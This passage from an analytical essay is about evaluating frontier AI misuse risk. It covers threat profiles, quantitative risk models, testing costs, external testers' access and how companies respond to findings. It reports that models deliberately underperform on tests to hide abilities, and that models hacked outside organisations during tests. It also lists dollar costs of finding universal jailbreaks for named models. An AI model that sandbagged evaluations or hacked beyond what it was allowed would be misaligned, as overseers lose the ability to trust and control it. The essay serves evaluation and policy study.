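For example, different attackers might try to steal customer records from a medium-sized company. One might be a beginner working alone with a public chatbot, $500 and a free week. Another might be a group of six experienced criminals with their own servers, $200,000 and four months. An evaluator could test both against a simulated company, but would need two different studies.

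| Design choice | Lone beginner | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Individuals without security training | Teams of six experienced security testers |
| Model | The public version, with safeguards | A version that doesn't refuse, with added tools |
| Starting point | The whole task | The steps that hold the group up |
| Equipment | A laptop and public software | Dedicated servers |
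| Computing budget | Up to $500 | Up to $200,000 |
| Length | One week | Repeated sessions over four months |

Suppose the beginners fail with or without the model, while the teams finish in six weeks instead of 12. The first study alone would suggest that the model is harmless, but the second shows that it could let an existing group carry out twice as many thefts a year. Evaluators can't settle the dispute over novices and experts by testing only one group and reporting the result as if it applied to everyone.

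The second study also costs much more, which gives a developer a reason to run only the first. Concentrating on the steps that hinder the group would save money, provided the evaluator has identified them correctly.

Neither profile includes an estimate of how many such attackers exist or how likely they are to try. Zhang's six attributes all describe an attacker's abilities, not their willingness to attack.

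### From attackers to expected harm

A quantitative risk model adds the missing numbers. In its simplest form,

*expected harm per year = number of actors × chance that each tries × chance of passing each step × harm per success.*

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out a similar method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, but use the number of attempts per actor instead of the chance that an actor tries. They estimate each factor first without AI, then again for a model with a given benchmark score.

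In an example with invented numbers, 1,000 people might attempt an attack, and 1% of them try in a given year, which makes ten attempts. The attack has three steps, with success rates of 20%, 10% and 50%. Multiplying these gives a 1% chance of success per attempt, so the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years.

If a model doubles the success rate of the second step to 20%, the expected number of successes doubles to 0.2 a year. If each success does $10 million of damage, the expected damage rises from $1 million to $2 million a year.

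If there were a fourth step that these people could already do every time, a model's help with it would not change the expected number of successes, even if the model scored 100% on a test of that step. Help with the third step could at most double the total, because its success rate is already 50%, while help with the second could multiply the total by ten. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore usually start with the step that people are most likely to fail.

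Patience also affects the result. If a failed second step does no lasting damage to the plan and the attacker can make three independent attempts at it, the chance of passing that step rises from 10% to 27%, and the expected number of successes rises to 0.27 a year without any help from AI.

Two published models apply similar reasoning to real dangers. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, supposes that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. If so, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. Righetti estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. If the average were a tenth of that, the estimate would fall to 1,200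 a year.

A risk model like this shows what an evaluation needs to measure. By a standard calculation, the completion figures from Active Site's trial are consistent with AI lowering completion by up to about ten points or raising it by up to about seven. The trial therefore gives no sign that mid-2025 models produced the ten-point rise in Righetti's scenario, although its participants, time limit and harmless tasks differ from the scenario's.

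*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* considers worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves. It assumes that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite methods of exploiting software flaws. In a pilot survey of security experts and successful forecasters, the median estimated chance that a worm attack would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled under that assumption. The result depends on the respondents' forecasts and on the assumption, which an evaluation would have to check.

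### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the three average success rates is correct only if the steps are independent. They often are not, because somebody skilled enough to pass one step is more likely to pass the next.

In the invented example, ten people try each year. On average, two can pass the first step, one can pass the second and five can pass the third. If the one who can pass the second step is an expert who can pass all three, there is one success a year, ten times the original estimate, although none of the three percentages has changed. If that person always fails the first step instead, there are no successes.

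A modeller can avoid this error by estimating the chance of passing each step among people who have passed the earlier ones. In the case of the expert, 20% of those who try pass the first step, 50% of those who pass the first also pass the second, and all of those pass the third. Multiplying these figures gives the correct 10% per attempt. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for estimates of this kind, but these are harder to give, and an expert who gives an overall average instead reintroduces the error.

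Threat profiles can help. Beginners and experts have different bottlenecks, so calculating risk separately for each group removes much of the dependence caused by mixing them.

### Nine experts and a simulated panel

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They linked each risk model to two hacking benchmarks. Experts then estimated how an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to each level of difficulty would change the number of attackers, their attempts, their success at each step and the damage.

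No data connect those benchmark scores to the success of real attacks, so the results depend on the experts' judgement. Murray and colleagues approached 43 experts, and nine accepted. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which required about 50 estimates from each expert, plus a discussion and a second round. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value without AI. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty.

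The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, where a developer needs them most.

For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts. Human and simulated experts both gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as large. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls simulated experts promising but notes that nobody has yet shown their estimates to be accurate in absolute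 terms.

With AI abilities at their late 2025 level, risk increased in seven of the nine risk models. It decreased in the other two, partly because simulated experts can overlook rare, very large losses. Suppose an attack usually costs its victim $1 million but costs $50 million one time in ten, for an average of $5.9 million. If a simulated expert ignores the $50 million losses and estimates $1 million to $2 million, the average falls to about $1.5 million, and AI appears to have made the attack less harmful. Murray and colleagues found that Claude, which simulated the experts, often gave ranges that were too narrow in this way. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

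Such errors accumulate quickly in the invented example, which has five inputs: the number of actors, the share who try and the three success rates. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the expected number of successes could be anywhere from one in 320 years to 3.2 a year. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the result could still easily be wrong by a factor of five.

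Comparisons are more reliable than absolute estimates. If AI doubles the success rate at the second step and changes nothing else, the total risk doubles whether there are 100 potential attackers or 10,000. But the decision to release a model also depends on the absolute risk, because a negligible risk may still be negligible after it doubles.

### What a model adds

This comparison is the basis of the marginal-risk approach. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article by Carter Musheno, an intern at the Washington policy institute CSIS, describes the approach as measuring the "distance to harm". Each attacker starts with some of the knowledge, money, equipment and access an attack requires, and AI may add to these. The attack becomes feasible when the attacker has enough of them to carry it out. That threshold depends on how difficult the attack is, not on how much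 damage it would do.

A model that explains uranium enrichment is little help to an ordinary person, who has no centrifuges or nuclear material. A state that already has both might gain much from help with the design. Musheno wants evaluators to report the intended harm, what the attacker already has, which obstacle the model weakens and which remain. Musheno also wants them to report any change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required expertise, and whether the same ability helps defenders.

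According to CSIS, updated guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, similarly compares the risk from a model with the risk from tools an attacker already has.

The comparison depends on what counts as already available. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a choice between a fixed baseline and one that moves as other models come out. A fixed baseline is consistent, but could hold back a careful developer while competitors release models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline allows "risk creep". If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the last one and every developer accepts that increase, ten releases raise the total by 63% without anyone breaking the rule. A developer that uses a moving baseline should therefore also report the change since a fixed date.

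### The price of getting past safeguards

An attacker who wants to misuse a model with safeguards must also put effort into defeating them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates this effort as the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable way past the safeguards that works on more than three-quarters of harmful requests in a given area.

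FAR.AI published results for four models on 29 July 2026. Finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost $58 across all the areas tested and $24 for hacking alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000. Developers have since released newer models, so these figures are not a current ranking.

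Evaluators can compare the cost of a jailbreak with an attacker's budget, which they cannot do with a refusal rate. On Zhang's scale, a Minimal attacker could afford the jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini. Even $14,000 is within the Low tier, but FAR.AI's evidence stops at that figure, and the true cost could be much higher.

The figures are also imperfect estimates of what an attacker would pay. They assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools, and FAR.AI found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. Once somebody has found a jailbreak, others may get it for nothing, or a group could split the cost, with 100 people paying $140 each for a $14,000 jailbreak. Attackers can also choose the least protected model that suits their purpose, so one developer's strong safeguards may do little to reduce the total risk.

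*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes attacker effort in a risk model for a hypothetical biological threat. Red teamers measure how much effort it takes to get dangerous answers, and the risk model combines this with the expected number of attempts and the time attackers would invest. It then estimates annual risk, which a developer can compare with and without the safeguards. The risk model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it would not account for a sudden surge like the one in requests to Grok.

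### Outside ratings of the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Risk modelling falls under the heading of risk identification, where the median score was 16%. Companies could have improved considerably by copying one another, but a company that adopted the best practices found among all 12 would still have scored only 47%.

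Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words such as "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. By comparison, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Without some limit, a company can't use a risk model to decide whether a result is acceptable.

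Stelling and colleagues rated what companies had written, so a company that does good work without describing it would score badly. They also focused more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was. The raters worked at SaferAI, which had helped develop the framework they used and also produced the risk models in the two papers by Murray and colleagues. Anthropic and Meta have since revised their policies, so the scores reflect company policies as they stood in 2025.

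Companies may also have a legal reason to describe attackers vaguely. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published policy. A promise to test against "low-skilled actors" is harder to break than a promise to test against 50 undergraduates with eight weeks and $1,000 each.

### The case against detailed threat models

One objection is false precision. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argues that complex models are justified for nuclear risk because the modelling contributes much of the result. For hacking, the commenter sees little gain from multiplying an expert's guess about one attacker by the numbers of attackers and attacks. The commenter does support asking experts to explain their guesses so that others can check the reasoning.

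Murray and colleagues reply that publishing numbers lets experts find out exactly where they disagree. A forecast of ten times as much damage can also be checked against what happens, which is hard to do with a claim of "significant uplift". This argument is good for common crimes such as phishing, because researchers could compare forecasts with records, though Murray and colleagues admit that those records are patchy. It is weaker for engineered epidemics, because several decades without one would be little help in judging whether the annual risk was 0.15% or 1%. For such threats, risk models are more useful for finding the assumptions that matter than for deciding whether a precise limit has been passed.

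Secrecy is a more practical problem. Attackers could learn from a detailed threat model which step is hardest or which kind of attacker a company has overlooked. But if companies keep everything private, outsiders can't tell whether two similar test results refer to similar attackers. Zhang points to ratings of companies' environmental and social records, where six agencies measured different things and the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

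Zhang proposes a public registry in which companies record each attacker profile, with dangerous details removed, before they know the test results. This seems a reasonable compromise, since stating that a test represents five people with $50,000 and a month reveals much less than listing the steps they would take. Recording the profile in advance also prevents a company from deciding, after a worrying result, that the test had assumed an unrealistically capable attacker. Companies could still disagree about which attackers matter, but the registry would show where they disagree.

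The hardest objection to answer is that threat profiles may leave out the real attacker. xAI expected a few attackers who wanted to stay anonymous, but the attackers were ordinary users acting in public. In July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, there was no human attacker to profile. Zhang's taxonomy covers people who misuse a model, but not a model that acts on its own. Murray and colleagues say their method can't handle entirely new kinds of threat.

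A written profile makes some omissions easier to notice. If every test in a registry assumes a lone beginner, readers can see that no one has tested groups. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends updating threat models in response to incidents and new research. Neither measure reveals a danger that no one has thought of, so developers also need red teamers who are free to ignore the profiles, and monitoring for unexpected kinds of use after release.

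## Money, time and access: whether testing can keep pace

Testing a model against a realistic attacker can take months. Developers typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release, according to Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's biology trial and wrote about it for METR. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The whole project took a team of four more than a year. They had to design and pilot the tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 beginners before the eight weeks of laboratory work could start.

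### What a trial costs

The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with the cost of two biology benchmarks. The Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, and LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biology research, $2.9 million.

Developers can save money by running the same benchmark on every new model, but it is useful for ruling out danger only until models beat the experts, which Righetti says usually happens within months. If a $2.9 million benchmark lasts six months, replacing it each time costs $5.8 million a year, compared with $3.8 million for two trials a year. A $0.4 million benchmark that lasted equally long would cost $0.8 million a year.

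This comparison somewhat favors trials, because Active Site's was too small to settle its main question. A trial would need about 500 people to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial of 500 would cost $6.2 million, but the actual cost would be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding staff, especially people who can organise such a study. These organisers have to help novices get good results from unfamiliar models, and search hundreds of pages of records for bad advice from a model. A permanent team could work faster than a new one. The article advertises jobs at Active Site, so Righetti has some stake in this conclusion, but four people working for a year is good evidence that the work is labour-intensive.

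### Two trials a year

Righetti proposes that developers keep running benchmarks on each new model, while a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, checks whether the benchmarks still predict what people can do. One trial could cover several models, so each release would not need its own. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting participants and observe how their results changed as new models came out.

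Even on this schedule, the results would come late. Suppose a trial starts every 26 weeks, runs for eight and takes another eight to analyse. The results would arrive 16 weeks after a model's release if it came out just before a trial started, and 42 weeks after if it just missed the start.

The plan therefore depends on being able to reverse a release. A developer can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result if it has kept the model's weights private, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. Righetti argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but accepts that the plan also fails if too much could go wrong between trials or if the next trial is too far away.

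Many people could be harmed in those few months, even if the model is closed. In Righetti's bioterrorism scenario, AI adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about 9,700 over 42 weeks. The scenario may be much too pessimistic, but developers would run the trial to find that out, and people would be using the model in the meantime. Righetti therefore wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are necessary. Filters for dangerous requests about biology probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

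Several of the threat models call for trials with experts, which would be even slower. Teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now.

### How quickly tests wear out

The ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. At the time, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard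 setup.

Nearly every model failed ARC-AGI-3 in spring, but by the end of autumn the benchmark was close to saturation. The same model scored either 70.3% or 100%, depending on the elicitation. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure danger, but a test of dangerous abilities that saturated as quickly would be useful for only one or two model releases.

Anyone who treated expert performance as the safety limit could never have used the finished Virology Capabilities Test to clear a new frontier model. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, but a model from February 2024 had already beaten the median expert.

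Harder tests help only if they stay difficult for longer than they took to build. AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build, and both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tested them.

### Staff, pay and computing

Public testing bodies have to keep up with this while paying government salaries. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 36 for late July. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all of those are new posts in the safety unit, the unit will roughly double in size.

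Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that the office advertised jobs with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000 and still had empty senior posts. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Forty people at the top of the EU range would cost $4.8 million a year, less than the cost of five people at $1 million each.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to make up to $205 billion in capital expenditures in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is about 43,000 times the safety unit's wage bill.

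The ratio is a poor measure of the quality of testing. Most capital spending goes on data centres and equipment that serve customers, and building more of them doesn't make a test 43,000 times harder. The wage bill also leaves out computing, outside contractors and every other public tester. Some important tests are cheap to run. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt on Zero Energy cost $168. But the pay figures do show that a public body can't outbid developers for the few people who know how to design such a test.

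A better comparison is with what developers spend on similar work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, five times the top EU salary. Giving 40 public testers the same amount of AI would cost $24 million a year. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, but an outside tester might have to pay list price unless the developer provides free access.

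### What outside testers can see

Outside testers also need access to the model, and developers decide how much to give them. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, argues that Apollo Research, METR and the US government's testing centre all lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. It then defines three levels of access.

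| Level | What testers can do | What they learn from the developer | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers and written reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Basic facts about training, tools and internal test results, and how the safeguards work | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also train the model further and see how probable it considers each output | Also a detailed account of the developer's test methods | A large jump in ability |
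| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal activity | Also full test reports and a breakdown of the training data | A release decision that depends on the result |

AL2 access matters when, for example, a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. By the three-over-*n* rule, a tester with AL1 access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester with AL2 access can give the model that exact answer and calculate its probability directly. The calculation covers only the wording the tester thought of, so it complements ordinary sampling.

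AL3 would let outsiders repeat the experiments in which Anthropic suppressed a model's awareness of being tested. Charnock and colleagues found no outside evaluators with this access to a closed model. They think developers could provide AL2 now. But they based the levels on public information, and some testers may have more access than they have disclosed.

Time is often the tightest limit. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they will meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, testers using their existing tools can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They have no time to design a new test or repeat one that failed for technical reasons.

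Even 20 business days would not be enough for a trial like Active Site's, which had 39 daily sessions. But the developer may keep changing the model during a longer pre-release test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview between AISI's two tests.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Testers could leak a way around the safeguards, steal commercial secrets or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. Supervising them also takes staff time. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of access to the security risks they create.

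Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, a record of everything testers do and one employee who coordinates the visit. Testers can also work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. These measures are reasonable for AL1 and AL2 but less convincing for AL3, where the information that makes a test more accurate could also help someone reconstruct parts of the model.

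More access of one kind does not make up for too little of another. A tester with full details of the training data may still miss a hidden behaviour that only the model's internals would reveal, and a tester with access to the internals needs more time to examine them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent that works for hours takes longer to test, so testers can do less in a week of access than they could before.

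### What model reports leave out

People without special access have to rely on what developers publish. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Developers who follow it report, among other things, which threat a test concerns, how they got the model to perform, how uncertain the score is, how human experts did, and how much time staff had to interpret the results before release.

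Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria they counted were not met by any report. Each of the other 16 was at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report gave an example question, fully described the elicitation, or specified which results would have changed the company's conclusion about the model's abilities.

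Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score on the virology test, 59%, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The two versions also had slightly different questions, but the easier format may have failed to show a difference between the models. OpenAI's report named the format but didn't explain that it could have this effect.

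Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts took the virology test in a harder format, so that comparison favours the model. Even so, readers of the original chart could see that Gemini was improving, but not that it had reached expert level.

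Some of the missing details are sensitive. An example question might name a dangerous pathogen, and a full account of the elicitation methods might help an attacker or a competitor. Reed and colleagues suggest removing the dangerous words from the question and showing the methods to an independent party who can vouch for them. But neither security nor competition explains why a company would not say what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Publishing that in advance would let outsiders check whether the company changed its threshold after seeing the score.

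All three reviewers helped to write STREAM, and they judged only three reports, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. They also thought reporting was improving. *STREAM (ChemBio)* covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could score highly by fully describing a bad test, and a high score would not mean that its model was safe.

### Whether companies act on what testers find

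A good test changes little if the developer ignores the result. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (18 November 2026), by Casper, Singh and colleagues at Harvard, traced what happened after outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, containing 1,120 separate findings. They classified 211 of the findings as evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or at an identifiable developer, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

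Casper and colleagues found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that the company explicitly linked to the finding.

The 86% figure is better read as an upper limit on how often companies did nothing about a warning, because a company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid advertising it, or include the fix in a new model without crediting the tester. An outsider can confirm a specific response to the other 25 findings, or 14%.

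Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. They compare this with food, medicines, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and checking the repair. Establishing these procedures is probably more urgent than producing more findings, since without them a larger evaluation budget would mostly add to the findings that get no public response.

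### New powers and promises

The EU now has some of the powers that outside testers lack. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can restrict market access. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that it can also commission independent evaluations, including access to source code. That would let the small AI Office draw on outside expertise if it can find qualified testers who don't depend on developers for their income.

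The first major use of these powers has been slow. In October, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about separate incidents that summer in which each company's models had hacked outside organisations during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing their replies in early December and that any formal investigation might not open until January. By then OpenAI had moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra. An investigation can still find faults in how a company contains its tests, and those faults outlast any one model, but it can't inform decisions about models already in use.

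The United States has relied on promises. Six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. In December they agreed dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

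- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The accord sets no deadline for auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The order is also awkward, because companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. The companies may also write those standards themselves. None of the listed commitments requires a company to publish an auditor's findings or respond to them, which is the weakness Casper and colleagues identified. The accord could still improve on current practice if auditors get something like AL2 access and enough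 time to use it.

### Why more money may not be enough

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that some limits of testing would remain however much developers and governments spent. It rejects two assumptions often made in arguments that a model is safe: that the model can't cause harm with an ability it has not shown in tests, and that warning signs will appear before dangerous abilities do.

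A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's first result on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2 badly understated the danger. The model at first exploited only 5% of one type of software flaw. After researchers built better software around it, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

To assess misuse by people, testers need to find only what attackers could get the model to do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle if testers are better than attackers at getting the model to do things. Testers can have an advantage, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but outdoing a state with its own experts is much harder, especially since outsiders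 can't know how capable that state is.

More investment would help with this part of the problem, because better-paid testers with more time would find more of what attackers find. Testers can also measure how scores change as they put in more effort. A score that stops rising is some evidence of a ceiling, but a new method could raise it again. In AISI's simulated networks, the models' results kept improving with more compute.

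Forecasting is harder to fix. Developers look for a warning level of ability that a model should reach before the dangerous level. Suppose ability doubles every *D* months, the dangerous level is *B* times the warning level, and evaluators test every *T* months. If a model reaches the warning level just after one test, evaluators won't notice until the next, so the time left to prepare is

*D × log₂B − T.*

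AISI estimates a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. At that rate, a fourfold gap between the warning level and the dangerous level takes 9.4 months to cross. Testing every six months could leave only 3.4 months to build safeguards. If the safeguards take six months to build, the dangerous level would have to be almost six times the warning level to leave enough time.

The formula assumes steady progress, which Barnett and Thiergart think is unsafe. A breakthrough could carry a model past both levels between tests. The dangerous ability might also appear at the same time as the supposed warning sign, or without it, and then *B* gives no margin. Forecasts that assumed steady progress would have missed Mythos Preview's jump above AISI's trend. Forecasts can also be too high, as when far fewer of Active Site's AI group finished than experts and forecasters had expected. Only underestimates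 are dangerous, but both errors support the claim that capability tests are a poor basis for prediction.

Models that act on their own pose a deeper problem, because they might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out, or hide abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. Further training can sometimes force a model to show what it can do, but only where people can supply examples of success, and nobody can do that for a kind of attack that no human has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that good behaviour in a test can ever establish what a model will do elsewhere, and later research on evaluation awareness has mostly strengthened that point.

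They conclude that evaluations are useful but should not be the main way of ensuring safety. Their argument applies to tests that observe behaviour. Better methods for reading a model's internal activity could weaken that argument, which is another reason to develop AL3 access. Current methods, however, can't reliably show what a model intends.

### Slower releases, faster tests and later checks

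One response is to slow development to a speed that testing can match. If developers lengthened the doubling time from 4.7 to 8 months, a fourfold gap would take 16 months to cross under the formula. Tests every six months would then leave at least 10 months to prepare, instead of 3.4.

Pacing AI development requires a measure of progress. Governments have often used the amount of computing used in training because it is easy to count. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) gives a reason to measure ability more directly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in models' abilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could therefore increase ability quickly while staying within a limit on computing.

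Measuring ability again depends on elicitation. The share of a model's ability that tests find varies, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. This can distort the measured growth rate, whereas always finding half would not. A company under a speed limit would also have a reason to test less thoroughly. Nor can a speed limit rely on saturated tests, and AISI has already been unable to measure the time horizons of the best models because its tasks were too short.

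A single developer that slows down may also lose ground to others, so pacing probably needs a law or an agreement. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Models' hacking ability would grow about 14-fold in that time at AISI's rate.

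Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful model could cause harm while its developer is still training it or using it internally, so pacing would have to cover those stages as well as release.

Automation could shorten *T*, the other term in the formula. If models could write, run and grade tests every month, *T* would fall from six months to one, and the time to prepare in the example would rise from 3.4 months to 8.4 without any slowdown in development. Automation is most realistic for hacking and programming, where a computer can run the whole test. Automated testers could also search a trial's records for bad advice, a task that Righetti's team found laborious.

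Automation helps less with trials that involve people or living cells. Suppose a trial takes 52 weeks, eight of them in the laboratory. If automation cut the other 44 weeks by three-quarters, the trial would still take 19. Automated tests may also share the blind spots of the models they check, so people would need to verify a sample of the results. And if developers use AI to speed up their own research, *D* may fall along with *T*. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, even monthly tests would leave four months to prepare, little more than before.

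Monitoring after release is meant to catch what earlier tests miss. Charnock and colleagues report that companies that sign the EU's code already have to give outside monitors the versions of a model with the fewest safeguards, along with its written reasoning. Because monitoring tracks real users and failures, it avoids much of the guesswork about how people will use a model. It works best for frequent harms that a company can stop quickly. For example, it would have caught Grok's sexualised images within a day if anyone had been counting them.

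Monitoring may give no warning of a rare catastrophe before the first case. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't observe most of the model's use or withdraw the model if it learns of a danger. It therefore has to do any testing before publishing the weights, even if the testing takes longer than the release schedule allows.
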